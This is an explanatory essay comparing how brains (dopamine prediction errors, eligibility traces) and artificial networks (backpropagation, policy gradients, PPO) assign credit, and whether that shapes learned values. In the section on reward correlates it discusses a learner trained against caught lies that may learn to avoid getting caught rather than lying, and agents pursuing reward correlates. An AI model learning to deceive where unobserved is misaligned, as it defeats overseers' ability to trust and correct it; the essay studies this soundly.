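# Does the way credit is assigned decide which values reinforcement instils? Brains and backpropagation compared

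## What is credit assignment, and why might it shape values?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's past actions led to the feedback it received, and which parts of the learner should change in response. Any system that learns from reward has to solve this problem. Animals appear to do so with chemical signals such as dopamine and with changes at individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Artificial neural networks mostly use backpropagation, which calculates how much each adjustable number in the network affected the result. Researchers disagree about whether this difference affects the values a learner acquires.

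A simple example shows where the disagreement comes from. A child at a table sees a red cup, hears a parent's voice, reaches out and drinks some sweet juice, which the child's brain registers as a reward. Afterwards the child may be fonder of red cups, the parent's company or juice, or may just reach more readily for whatever is on the table. The cup, the voice, the juice and the reaching all accompanied the sweetness, and the reward carries no information about which liking or habit to strengthen.

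### Reward, return, learning rule, value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. In the standard formalism, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour: for each state $s$ it gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action $a$. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

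$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

Here $S_k$ and $A_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, $R$ is the reward they produce, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a juice reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, to the present return. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

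To get from a poor policy to a better one, an agent needs a learning rule, which that formula doesn't provide. The learning rule determines how each connection changes after feedback. Two agents can share the same reward, data and architecture (how the learner's parts connect to one another) and still have different learning rules.

A disposition is a tendency to act or think in a certain way in certain situations. A value, as the word is used here, is a disposition to pursue something and to keep pursuing it when it no longer coincides with reward. Calling something a value in this sense does not imply approval of it. (Reinforcement learning researchers also use "value" differently, for the expected return from a state, which is a prediction.) De Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, similarly defines value by its role in cognition, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its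 size. He imagines a man called Kurt who lives for holiness, and we can explain everything Kurt does without settling whether anything is holy.

### Pulling the cup away from the juice

As long as the cup, the voice and the juice arrive together, nobody can tell from the child's behaviour which of them the child has come to care about. For example, suppose that a scene's pull on the child is the sum of three weights, for the red cup, the parent's voice and having something within reach. All three start at zero, and the juice is a reward of 1. One learning rule compares the total pull with the reward after each drink and shares the shortfall equally among whatever was present, so each weight ends at 1/3. Another rule gives the whole shortfall to the most conspicuous thing, say the cup, and ends with weights of 1, 0 and 0.

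At the usual table the two children can't be told apart, because the total pull is 1 for both. But if the red cup is placed, empty, on a high shelf in a silent room, its pull is 1/3 on the first child and 1 on the second. The children had the same experience and the same reward, so the difference comes only from the rule that assigned credit. This model is deliberately crude and proves nothing about real brains or networks, but it shows that such a difference is possible and that one would have to look for it outside the usual setting.

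In the model, persistence is also a matter of degree. If the red cup keeps appearing without juice, either rule will gradually reduce the cup's weight towards zero, so the result depends on when the agent is tested. An experimenter can switch off learning in an artificial agent before testing it, but not in a child or a rat, so their first few choices after the separation are the informative ones.

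In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that selecting agents for high reward also favours agents that obtain its correlates, the things that reliably accompany reward during training. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for high reward then favours agents that reach red things exactly as strongly as agents that reach the goal. The reward signal itself is another candidate for what the agent learns to pursue. Turner therefore reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably picks reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

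This test is hard to run on people. Turner suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the pleasure. But he says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal, so it is unclear what that choice would reveal about whether people value reward.

Some correlates always occur together during training. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. They are the same penalty, because a lie can be penalised only if someone catches it, even though the first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous. A learner given this penalty might come to avoid lying, or might come to avoid getting caught. The difference would show in its behaviour only when it could lie without getting caught.

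### Credit across time and credit across parts

The child's problem has two parts. First, the child did several things before the juice came: called out, climbed onto a chair, then reached. Second, many nerve cells were active at each of those moments, but only some of them had anything to do with what the child did.

Temporal credit assignment divides credit among the moments. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis from 2021, describes it as assigning credit for the outcomes of a sequence of experiences to the actions that could have contributed to them. Structural credit assignment divides credit for an action's outcome among the many internal components that could have been involved in producing the action. In a neural network these are the individual connections. (The word "structural" has another use in work on teams of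 agents, where Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, applies it to the question of which member contributed what. Here it always refers to the parts of one learner.)

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the temporal problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". A common shortcut is to credit whatever happened most recently. Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after it, therefore because of it") and illustrate its weakness with a standard test problem. An agent sees a weather forecast and either picks up an umbrella or leaves it. It then makes a long series of decisions that have no effect. At the end it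 may rain, and the agent gets a reward if it has the umbrella and a penalty if it doesn't. The longer the series, the harder it is for a recency-based learner to connect the rain with the first decision. In the child's case, such a learner would strengthen whatever was close to the sip of juice, including the red cup, and barely strengthen the decision to go to the kitchen.

Arumugam and Griffiths also point out that the field still lacks an agreed formal definition of the credit assignment problem. They propose measuring how much information each step of behaviour carries about the eventual return, then comparing the resulting profile with that of the best possible policy. This may well be a good measure of how efficiently an agent learns, but it would not distinguish the two children. They behave identically at the table, so they get identical scores there, and accurate credit in this sense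 does not settle the question about values.

Tavakoli also separates exploration from credit assignment, a distinction that matters for experiments. Exploration means discovering useful experiences, and credit assignment means incorporating those experiences once the agent has had them. If a child has never drunk from a blue cup, for example, no learning rule can assign credit to blue cups.

### Demski's definition and two distinctions

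The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, gives a broader definition that covers brains, networks and even companies. Someone or something working on a task uses a strategy made of interacting pieces and receives feedback about how well things are going. Credit assignment is the problem of using that feedback to improve the strategy.

Demski illustrates credit assignment with a dispute from early machine learning. In the 1970s John Holland began work on classifier systems, programs made of many small rules that paid one another. A rule that produced a good output earned money and passed some back to the rules that had activated it. The scheme suffered from parasites, rules that earned money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. A rival school gave up on paying individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of them, selected by overall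 performance. Demski likens Holland's approach to a firm that promotes good employees and fires bad ones, and the rival approach to customers choosing between firms.

Holland's systems assigned credit locally, to individual pieces, while the rival school's assigned it globally. Holland's systems also learned online, updating as they went along, whereas the rival systems learned offline, judging each complete set of rules after a trial. Demski observes that the old debate treated these two distinctions as one, although neither implies the other. Backpropagation, he writes, turned global feedback into local credit in a theoretically sound way. Separately, methods such as Q-learning (which learns to estimate the return from each action in each state) made it possible to assign credit online, even when an agent takes the critical action at time 12 and sees no payoff until time 32. Global credit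 can also be combined with online learning. Demski describes a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the agent periodically compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average and, if the recent average is worse, undoes all its recent changes at once.

Brains and artificial networks tend to differ in several ways at once, so a difference in what they value need not come from how they assign credit. For example, an animal learns while it lives, whereas a large network often learns from big batches of finished episodes, and the timing of the updates could be responsible instead. The word "local" also has two meanings here. Demski means that credit reaches individual pieces, and backpropagation is local in that sense. Neuroscientists call a learning rule local only if it needs no information beyond what is available at the connection itself, such as the activity on either side of it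 and a broadcast chemical signal, and backpropagation does not meet that condition.

### Two positions

On the first view, the learning rule helps to select the values. Reward causes an update that strengthens particular thoughts and actions, and which ones it strengthens depends on how the learner assigns credit. The best-known source for this view is shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives an example in which seeing a friend smile triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. David Udell writes in *Shard Theory* (2022) that the programme aims to explain the systematic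 relationship between a learner's schedule of reinforcement and the values it acquires. Turner expects the reinforcement learning setup to affect substantially which values grow, but he offers this as a judgement and cites no experiment for it.

On the second view, the reward signal determines which values the learner acquires, and the learning rule is only the means of acquiring them. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern argued, against Turner, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms really do optimise reward. One reason to think so is that, under certain conditions, an algorithm trained for long enough provably reaches the best policy for its reward function. Both sides agree that reward strongly influences what is learned. Byrnes notes that the same code that trains AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, to win would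 make it superb at losing if losing earned +1 and winning –1.

That example changes the reward, but the dispute is about what happens when the reward stays fixed. If training eventually presents the cup without the juice, supporters of the second view have a good answer, because a learner that chases empty cups will lose reward and training will correct the error. If the cup and the juice always appear together, chasing cups loses no reward, so something else must determine which of the two the learner comes to value. The learning rule is one of several candidates.

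### What a fair test has to hold equal

People and machines also differ in their reward, experience, architecture and starting state, so we can learn little about the learning rule by simply comparing them. A test of the rule has to hold those other factors equal.

Reward is the most obvious influence on a learner's values, since changing its sign completely reverses AlphaZero's behaviour. Architecture also matters because a learner can only strengthen connections that it has, so one that cannot see colour will never come to value redness. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, a critique from psychology and neuroscience, similarly argues that a dog would probably end up with quite different values from a person's even after identical experiences. The critique uses this as an objection to shard theory, which it takes to predict that the order of experiences can change values a great deal,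 while the structure of the brain need not matter so long as the brain can form shards.

The starting state can matter just as much. If the first child in the arithmetic above starts with a liking for the cup of 1/2 and everything else stays the same, the equal-shares rule has a shortfall of only 1/2 to distribute, and the weights end at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The child ends up favouring the cup because of that initial liking, not because of the learning rule. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raises a similar confound, arguing that people learn to drive quickly partly because they already have years of everyday experience and an evolved visual system, and because other people designed the roads for human drivers. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

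Experience is the hardest of the four to control. It includes much that has nothing to do with reward. The same critique of shard theory suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them, and de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without having taken a bite. A learner's actions also determine part of its experience. Suppose two agents differ only in their learning rules, and after the first update one of them goes to the kitchen more often. From then on their experiences differ, and a difference in their final values might come as much from what they encountered there as from how they assigned credit. An experimenter can avoid this by feeding both agents the same recorded episodes. But then neither agent chooses its actions, so if learning rules shape values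 partly by changing what a learner does next, the experiment won't show that effect.

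## How does the brain assign credit for reward?

Most of what neuroscientists know about how the brain assigns credit comes from work on dopamine, a chemical that a few clusters of midbrain cells release across large parts of the brain. On the standard account, brief rises and falls in dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it had expected. When the child at the table tastes the juice, a burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once, so neuroscientists also have to explain why only some of them change.

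### The temporal-difference error

The mathematics comes from temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. A TD learner predicts future reward and corrects each prediction towards the next one. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the learner predicts from state $s$. After each step the learner computes an error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

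Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Everything in the formula is available one step later. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) point out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that a learner that waited for all its future rewards would have to remember until then which connections needed changing.

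Suppose a light comes on, a short pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with both predictions starting at 0. Nothing signals that the light is coming, so the prediction just before it stays at 0 throughout.

On the first trial there is no error until the juice arrives, which produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. Half of that error is added to the prediction for the pause, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial the learner moves from the light, where it predicts 0, to the pause, where it predicts 0.5. This produces an error of 0.5 before any juice has arrived and raises the prediction for the light to 0.25. The juice then produces an error of only $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the prediction for the pause rises to 0.75. On the third trial the light itself produces an error of 0.25, because the prediction jumps from 0 to 0.25 when it comes on.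 The step from light to pause produces an error of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and the juice produces an error of 0.25.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, the size of the reward, and they shift to earlier moments with training. If the juice doesn't arrive on a trial after long training, the error when it was due is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

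### What the dopamine recordings showed

Schultz had recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and no signal in between marked the time. These are the patterns in the last row of the table and in the calculation for missing juice. Schultz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the burst returned when a fully expected drop of juice came half a second early or late.

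The recordings suggest that the dopamine signal carries very little detail. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons gave each type of response, they behaved much alike, and they did not distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues recognised that an animal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty if its only guide were a single broadcast number measuring how much better things went than expected.

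An error signal can still affect which correlate of reward gains influence. In an effect called blocking, a rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, again followed by food, and afterwards the rat behaves as if the sound predicts nothing. The light already fully predicts the food, so no error remains to drive learning about the sound. The equal-shares rule from the example of the child works the same way. If the cup's weight is already 1 when someone starts singing at juice time, the shortfall is 0 and the song gains no weight, even though it now accompanies the juice as reliably as the cup does. Blocking is a result about predictions, though, and doesn't establish that the rat would keep seeking the light for its own sake after the food stopped.

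### From a broadcast signal to a change at one synapse

To turn a general signal into a specific change, a synapse needs some trace of its own recent activity. Most theories use a three-factor rule, a local learning rule that combines the activity of the sending cell, the activity of the receiving cell and a broadcast signal such as dopamine. In a common version, each synapse has an eligibility trace $e$, a temporary mark that makes it open to change:

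$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + x_t y_t, \qquad \Delta w_t = \alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t$$

When the sending cell ($x$) and the receiving cell ($y$) are active together, the trace goes up. It then decays, because $\lambda$ is less than 1. The strength $w$ of the synapse changes only when a dopamine signal $\delta$ arrives, in proportion to what remains of the trace.

Suppose the trace starts at 1 and halves every second. The child called out four seconds before the juice arrived, climbed onto the chair two seconds before, and reached one second before. When the juice arrives, the traces from these actions are 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. With a dopamine burst of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the synapses behind the calling strengthen by about 0.006, those behind the climbing by 0.025 and those behind the reaching by 0.05. A dip in dopamine of the same size would weaken them by the same amounts. Synapses that were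 silent throughout have no trace and do not change.

This handles short delays well, but it divides credit among the parts of the brain only crudely. Joint activity marks a synapse whether or not the synapse contributed to the outcome. If the sight of the cup and the sound of the voice drove the same cells equally hard, their synapses carry equal traces and receive equal credit. Over many occasions the errors can correct this, provided the cup sometimes appears without the juice. Some rules of this form provably follow the gradient of expected reward on average. But if the cup and the voice always come together, the split of credit depends on how strongly each drives the cells.

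### How long the mark lasts

The best evidence for such traces comes from the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that receives input from much of it and helps to select actions. Dopamine fibres there end close to the synapses that cortical cells form on striatal cells. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) used light to control dopamine and glutamate, the transmitter that cortical cells release, separately in slices of mouse brain. They watched the spines, tiny protrusions that carry these synapses and grow as the synapses strengthen. Dopamine promoted growth only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. The team attributed the narrow window to an enzyme that rapidly breaks down a messenger molecule in the cell's thin branches.

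Shindou and colleagues (2018) argue in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* that this experiment did not quite demonstrate a trace, because the dopamine arrived while the paired activity was still going on. In their own experiment, also in mouse striatum, they paired an input to a striatal cell with the cell's firing 10 milliseconds later, and repeated this 60 times. Without dopamine, the synapses weakened by about a third. When a drug blocked this weakening, a pulse of dopamine two seconds after each pairing strengthened the synapses by 27%. Dopamine given two seconds before the pairing, at the same time as it, or four seconds after it had no detectable effect.

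If that pattern is right, the trace takes a second or so to develop, whereas the simple formula assumes it is strongest immediately after the activity. The groups were small, with four to seven cells at each delay, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but weaker effect at the other delays. The statistics for the 27% figure are also inconsistent. The paper prints a *t* value of 2.16 with 12 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05, not the printed 0.009. The comparison without the drug, in which dopamine cancelled the usual weakening only at the two-second delay, is more secure.

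In both experiments the window was a few seconds, which is too short to connect the juice with the child's decision minutes earlier to go to the kitchen. TD learning is one way to cover longer delays. Once the light predicts juice, it sets off its own burst of dopamine, which can strengthen whatever the animal did just before the light. Credit then moves backwards through learned predictions, one short step at a time. Replay of past experience in the hippocampus may be another way to cover these delays.

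### Dopamine for a chosen movement

If traces of this kind guide learning in a living animal, a burst of dopamine should at first strengthen other actions as well as the one that caused it. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, tested this in mice moving freely in an open box. A program used data from a wireless motion sensor on each mouse to sort the animal's spontaneous movements into about 35 types. The team picked one type as the target, and whenever the mouse made that movement, a laser stimulated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, in a pattern that released about as much dopamine as a taste of sugar does in a hungry mouse. The dopamine neurons responded to the laser in fifteen mice but not in ten controls.

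This experiment had none of the food, levers or special places that usually accompany reward, so the mouse could associate the dopamine only with its own behaviour and whatever it was sensing at the time.

Within ten to fifteen stimulations, the target movement and movements that resembled it became more frequent, and very different ones became rarer. Transitions between movements also increased if they usually occurred during the stimulation or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they usually came afterwards. A movement's similarity to the target and its usual closeness in time together predicted the change in its frequency better than either did alone.

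With further stimulation, the credit narrowed. Many of the similar movements became more frequent and then less frequent, until the target was the most common movement. Errors by the sorting program can't explain the early spread, because the program set off the laser for the wrong movement only about once in 98,000 triggers. Tang and colleagues suggest that credit spreads because similar movements activate overlapping groups of striatal cells, so dopamine that arrives after one movement also strengthens synapses that help to produce similar ones.

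The team then required two movements in order, with any amount of other behaviour allowed in between. Fourteen of the fifteen mice eventually learned the sequence. Mice that naturally made the two movements close together learned quickly. Those that left long gaps first homed in on the second movement, the one immediately before the dopamine, and often improved suddenly once the typical gap had shrunk to less than about two to four seconds. Credit settled on the earlier movement only after the gap had shrunk this far. This gap matches the few seconds expected from the slice experiments.

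Most of these dispositions did not outlast the reward for long, which matters for the question of values. When the laser began to follow a different movement, the mice learned the new one and the old one fell back to its original frequency. When stimulation stopped, the target movement became less frequent too, though the mice still produced occasional bursts of it. Credit assignment still clearly shaped these dispositions, including some that never produced any dopamine. Tang and colleagues caution that a mouse in an empty box has a small repertoire, and that stimulating dopamine neurons is not the same as drinking sugar water.

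The brain's own dopamine seems to act similarly. According to *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, dopamine in one part of the striatum rises and falls as mice move about without a task or reward, and these fluctuations reinforce the accompanying movements over the following minutes.

### Does dopamine carry a prediction error at all?

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a serious rival to the TD account, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In their model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks an event as having a meaningful cause or effect rather than signalling a prediction error.

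Suppose the child sees the red cup 100 times in a week and gets juice on 10 of those occasions and at no other time. The forward probability, that juice follows the cup, is 10%, while the backward probability, that the cup preceded the juice, is 100%. A retrospective learner learns mostly when the reward arrives, by checking which things preceded it more often than they occur anyway. Without that comparison, it could also credit the kitchen ceiling, which precedes every drink. The learner can then use Bayes' rule to work out the forward probability, multiplying the backward probability by the ratio of juices to cups: $1 \times 10/100 = 0.1$.

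Mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirty mice that a quarter-second tone preceded a drop of sugar water. One group waited a minute between trials and had 50 trials a day, while another waited ten minutes and had six. The one-minute group needed 94 trials on average before the mice began to lick at the sound of the tone, and the ten-minute group needed 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. Most theories would expect the mice with 50 trials to learn much more each day. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. Gaps of 30 and 300 seconds also gave a tenfold difference, and a similar rule held for learning about shocks.

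Burke and colleagues conclude that how much is learned from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one, and that a retrospective model explains this naturally. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory that connects a reward with earlier events in ANCCR fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that each pairing teaches an animal a fixed amount, but weaker evidence against the prediction error itself. The TD formula contains a learning rate, $\alpha$, whose size the theory doesn't specify. A TD learner whose $\alpha$ grew in proportion to the gap between rewards would need about the same number of trials as these mice did. TD supporters would still have to explain why $\alpha$ grows with the gap, whereas the retrospective model already explains why learning depends on it.

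Another test adds rewards that do not follow the original cue. On the TD account, unannounced rewards raise the animal's general expectation, so the cue signals less of an improvement and loses some of its effect. If a second cue announces the extra rewards, the animal expects them only after that cue, and the original cue should lose less. Simple backward counting predicts no such difference, since in both cases the original cue is absent before the extra reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 paper that defends the retrospective view, reports that Qian and colleagues found a greater loss with unannounced rewards and took this as evidence for forward prediction. The paper calls that conclusion premature, arguing that two cues that precede the same reward may come to share a representation in the animal's brain, in which case the second cue would protect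 the first. This is possible, and it makes the experiment hard to interpret without an independent measure of whether the mice treat the two cues as alike.

If the retrospective account is right, animals still credit events that correlate with reward, but they use a somewhat different formula, which gives different results when cues occur without rewards or rewards without cues. But both sides agree that dopamine drives learning about events that precede reward.

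### Dopamine signals that ignore reward

Dopamine also carries different signals in different parts of the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the ventral striatum, at the lower front, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when the mouse moved towards the other side, and it did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected.

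The tail signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so it was not simply a record of movement either. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. In a simple version, if a mouse goes left after a high tone 80% of the time, going left gives an error of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, whether or not water follows. The error is much larger the first few times it goes left. This signal makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it does in a given situation.

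Artificial stimulation supported this reading. When the team boosted dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse chose a port in response to a sound, the mouse gradually came to favour that port for that sound. The same stimulation did not make mice prefer the place where they received it. By contrast, stimulating the ventral striatum did not significantly affect choices guided by sound, but it did draw mice to a port when they could choose freely.

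In the team's computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors failed to learn the task, because it just repeated its initial random choices. When the team added a system that learned from reward, that system found the right responses and the repetition system then stored them. The mice seemed to learn in the same order. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

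Reward starts the learning, but repetition can then preserve a response without further reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding part of the primate brain in which such associations survived for more than 100 days without reinforcement. A lasting response may not amount to a value, since a mouse that goes left whenever it hears a high tone need not be pursuing anything. To tell a habit from a value, an experimenter would have to block the usual movement and see whether the animal finds another way to the same end.

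Several laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the threat and action signals. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in two regions of the rat striatum also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues had any link to reward.

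So an animal doesn't have a single reward signal that an experimenter could copy into an artificial network, and some of the signals that train its behaviour are not about reward. A fair comparison of learning rules would have to hold these signals equal too.

### Credit within the cortex

The slice experiments on time windows concern synapses between the cortex and the striatum. They help explain how the sight of a red cup, once the cortex represents it, might become linked to a prediction of juice or to a reaching movement. They don't explain how the cortex comes to represent red cups, or how feedback about juice could reach a thought that led to the movement indirectly, through several steps.

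Schultz and colleagues described part of this problem in 1997. If dopamine delivers the same error to many areas of the cortex, one area may have to change because of another's bad predictions. They suggested that active areas might make nearby dopamine fibres more responsive, so that the error would have most effect where the prediction was made, and cited some experimental support. Shindou and colleagues cite evidence that cortical synapses have traces. In a 2015 study of rodent cortex, paired activity left silent marks at synapses, which dopamine-like chemicals later turned into strengthening or weakening.

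These ingredients would be enough for a three-factor rule in the cortex, but a trace records only that a synapse was recently active, not how much it contributed to the outcome through the cells between it and the movement. Backpropagation calculates that contribution in an artificial network. Nobody has yet established whether the cortex can approximate it.

The gap matters for values because the striatum can only credit patterns that the cortex sends it. One child's cortex might represent the cup and the parent's voice separately, while another's combines them into a single pattern for snack time. Dopamine could then attach credit to either the cup or the voice in the first child, but only to the combined pattern in the second. The two children could come to care about different things even if their dopamine signals and learning in the striatum were identical.

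## How does gradient descent assign credit for reward?

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out each connection's contribution, meaning how much a small change in its weight would change some measure of error or success. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error or raises the reward.

### Backpropagation with real numbers

Suppose a small network predicts how much juice is coming. It has two inputs, the red cup and the parent's voice, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both inputs feed two "hidden" units, A and B, which feed a single output.

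In the forward pass, each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds the results. When the cup and the voice are both present, the weights in the table below give A and B a value of $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ each. The output is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The juice is actually 1, so the prediction is 0.5 too low. The usual measure of error is half the squared difference, $E = \frac{1}{2}(y-d)^2 = 0.125$, where $y$ is the output and $d$ the correct answer.

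The backward pass starts from the output. Raising the output changes the error at a rate of $y - d = -0.5$. Raising A changes the output at a rate of 0.8, so it changes the error at a rate of $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$. For B the rate is $-0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. Each weight's derivative is the rate for the unit it feeds, multiplied by the activity it carries. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight changes by $-0.1$ times its derivative.

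| Connection | Weight before | Derivative of the error | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup to A | 0.4 | –0.4 | 0.44 |
| Voice to A | 0.1 | –0.4 | 0.14 |
| Cup to B | 0.1 | –0.1 | 0.11 |
| Voice to B | 0.4 | –0.1 | 0.41 |
| A to output | 0.8 | –0.25 | 0.825 |
| B to output | 0.2 | –0.25 | 0.225 |

The new prediction is about 0.60. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, also passed each unit's total through a nonlinear function, so the product includes that function's slope as well. In a deeper network, the same step repeats for each earlier layer.

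A and B were equally active, so a rule based on joint activity would give all four input connections the same credit. Backpropagation changes the connections into A four times as much as those into B, because A has four times the effect on the output. But it changes the cup's and the voice's connections to A by the same amount. The credit exactly measures each weight's effect on the error, at least for small changes, but it doesn't show which of two cues matters when they always appear together.

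### From an error to a reward

The network above had a correct answer to compare its output with. A reward provides no such answer, since it doesn't indicate what the learner should have done instead. Policy gradient methods deal with this by trying actions and making the better ones more probable:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights. Backpropagation computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which lists, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise the log probability of the chosen action. The advantage $A$ is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from the learner's usual behaviour in the same state. If the child's usual behaviour brings an average return of 0.6 and reaching brings 0.9, reaching has an advantage of 0.3. $\mathbb{E}$ means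 an average over the episodes that the policy produces.

To see how reward affects the weights, suppose the same small network's output is now a score for reaching. A standard S-shaped function turns the score of 0.5 into a 0.62 probability of reaching. If the child reaches, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the score is $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$. With an advantage of 1, the network sends 0.38 backwards. The connections into A receive 0.30 each and those into B 0.08 each, again a ratio of about four to one. An advantage of $-1$ would reverse every sign but not change the ratio.

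For any single action, the reward sets only the sign and overall size of the update. The network's current weights and activity determine how the update is divided among the connections. This looks much like a three-factor rule, with the advantage in place of dopamine and the gradient in place of the eligibility trace.

### Three ways to estimate the advantage

Nobody knows the true advantage, so each algorithm estimates it. REINFORCE, the simplest, takes the total reward of an episode and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, applies this to language models by treating a complete answer as the episode and each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The reward may come from a unit test or a model of human preferences. The update is $(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ summed over all the tokens, where $R$ is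 the reward and $b$ the baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimates less noisy, and doesn't bias them as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. It maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

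where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, there is no further gain from raising it above 0.12. At the first step, when $\rho_t$ is 1, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. PPO usually estimates the advantage with a critic, a second learned function that predicts the return from each state.

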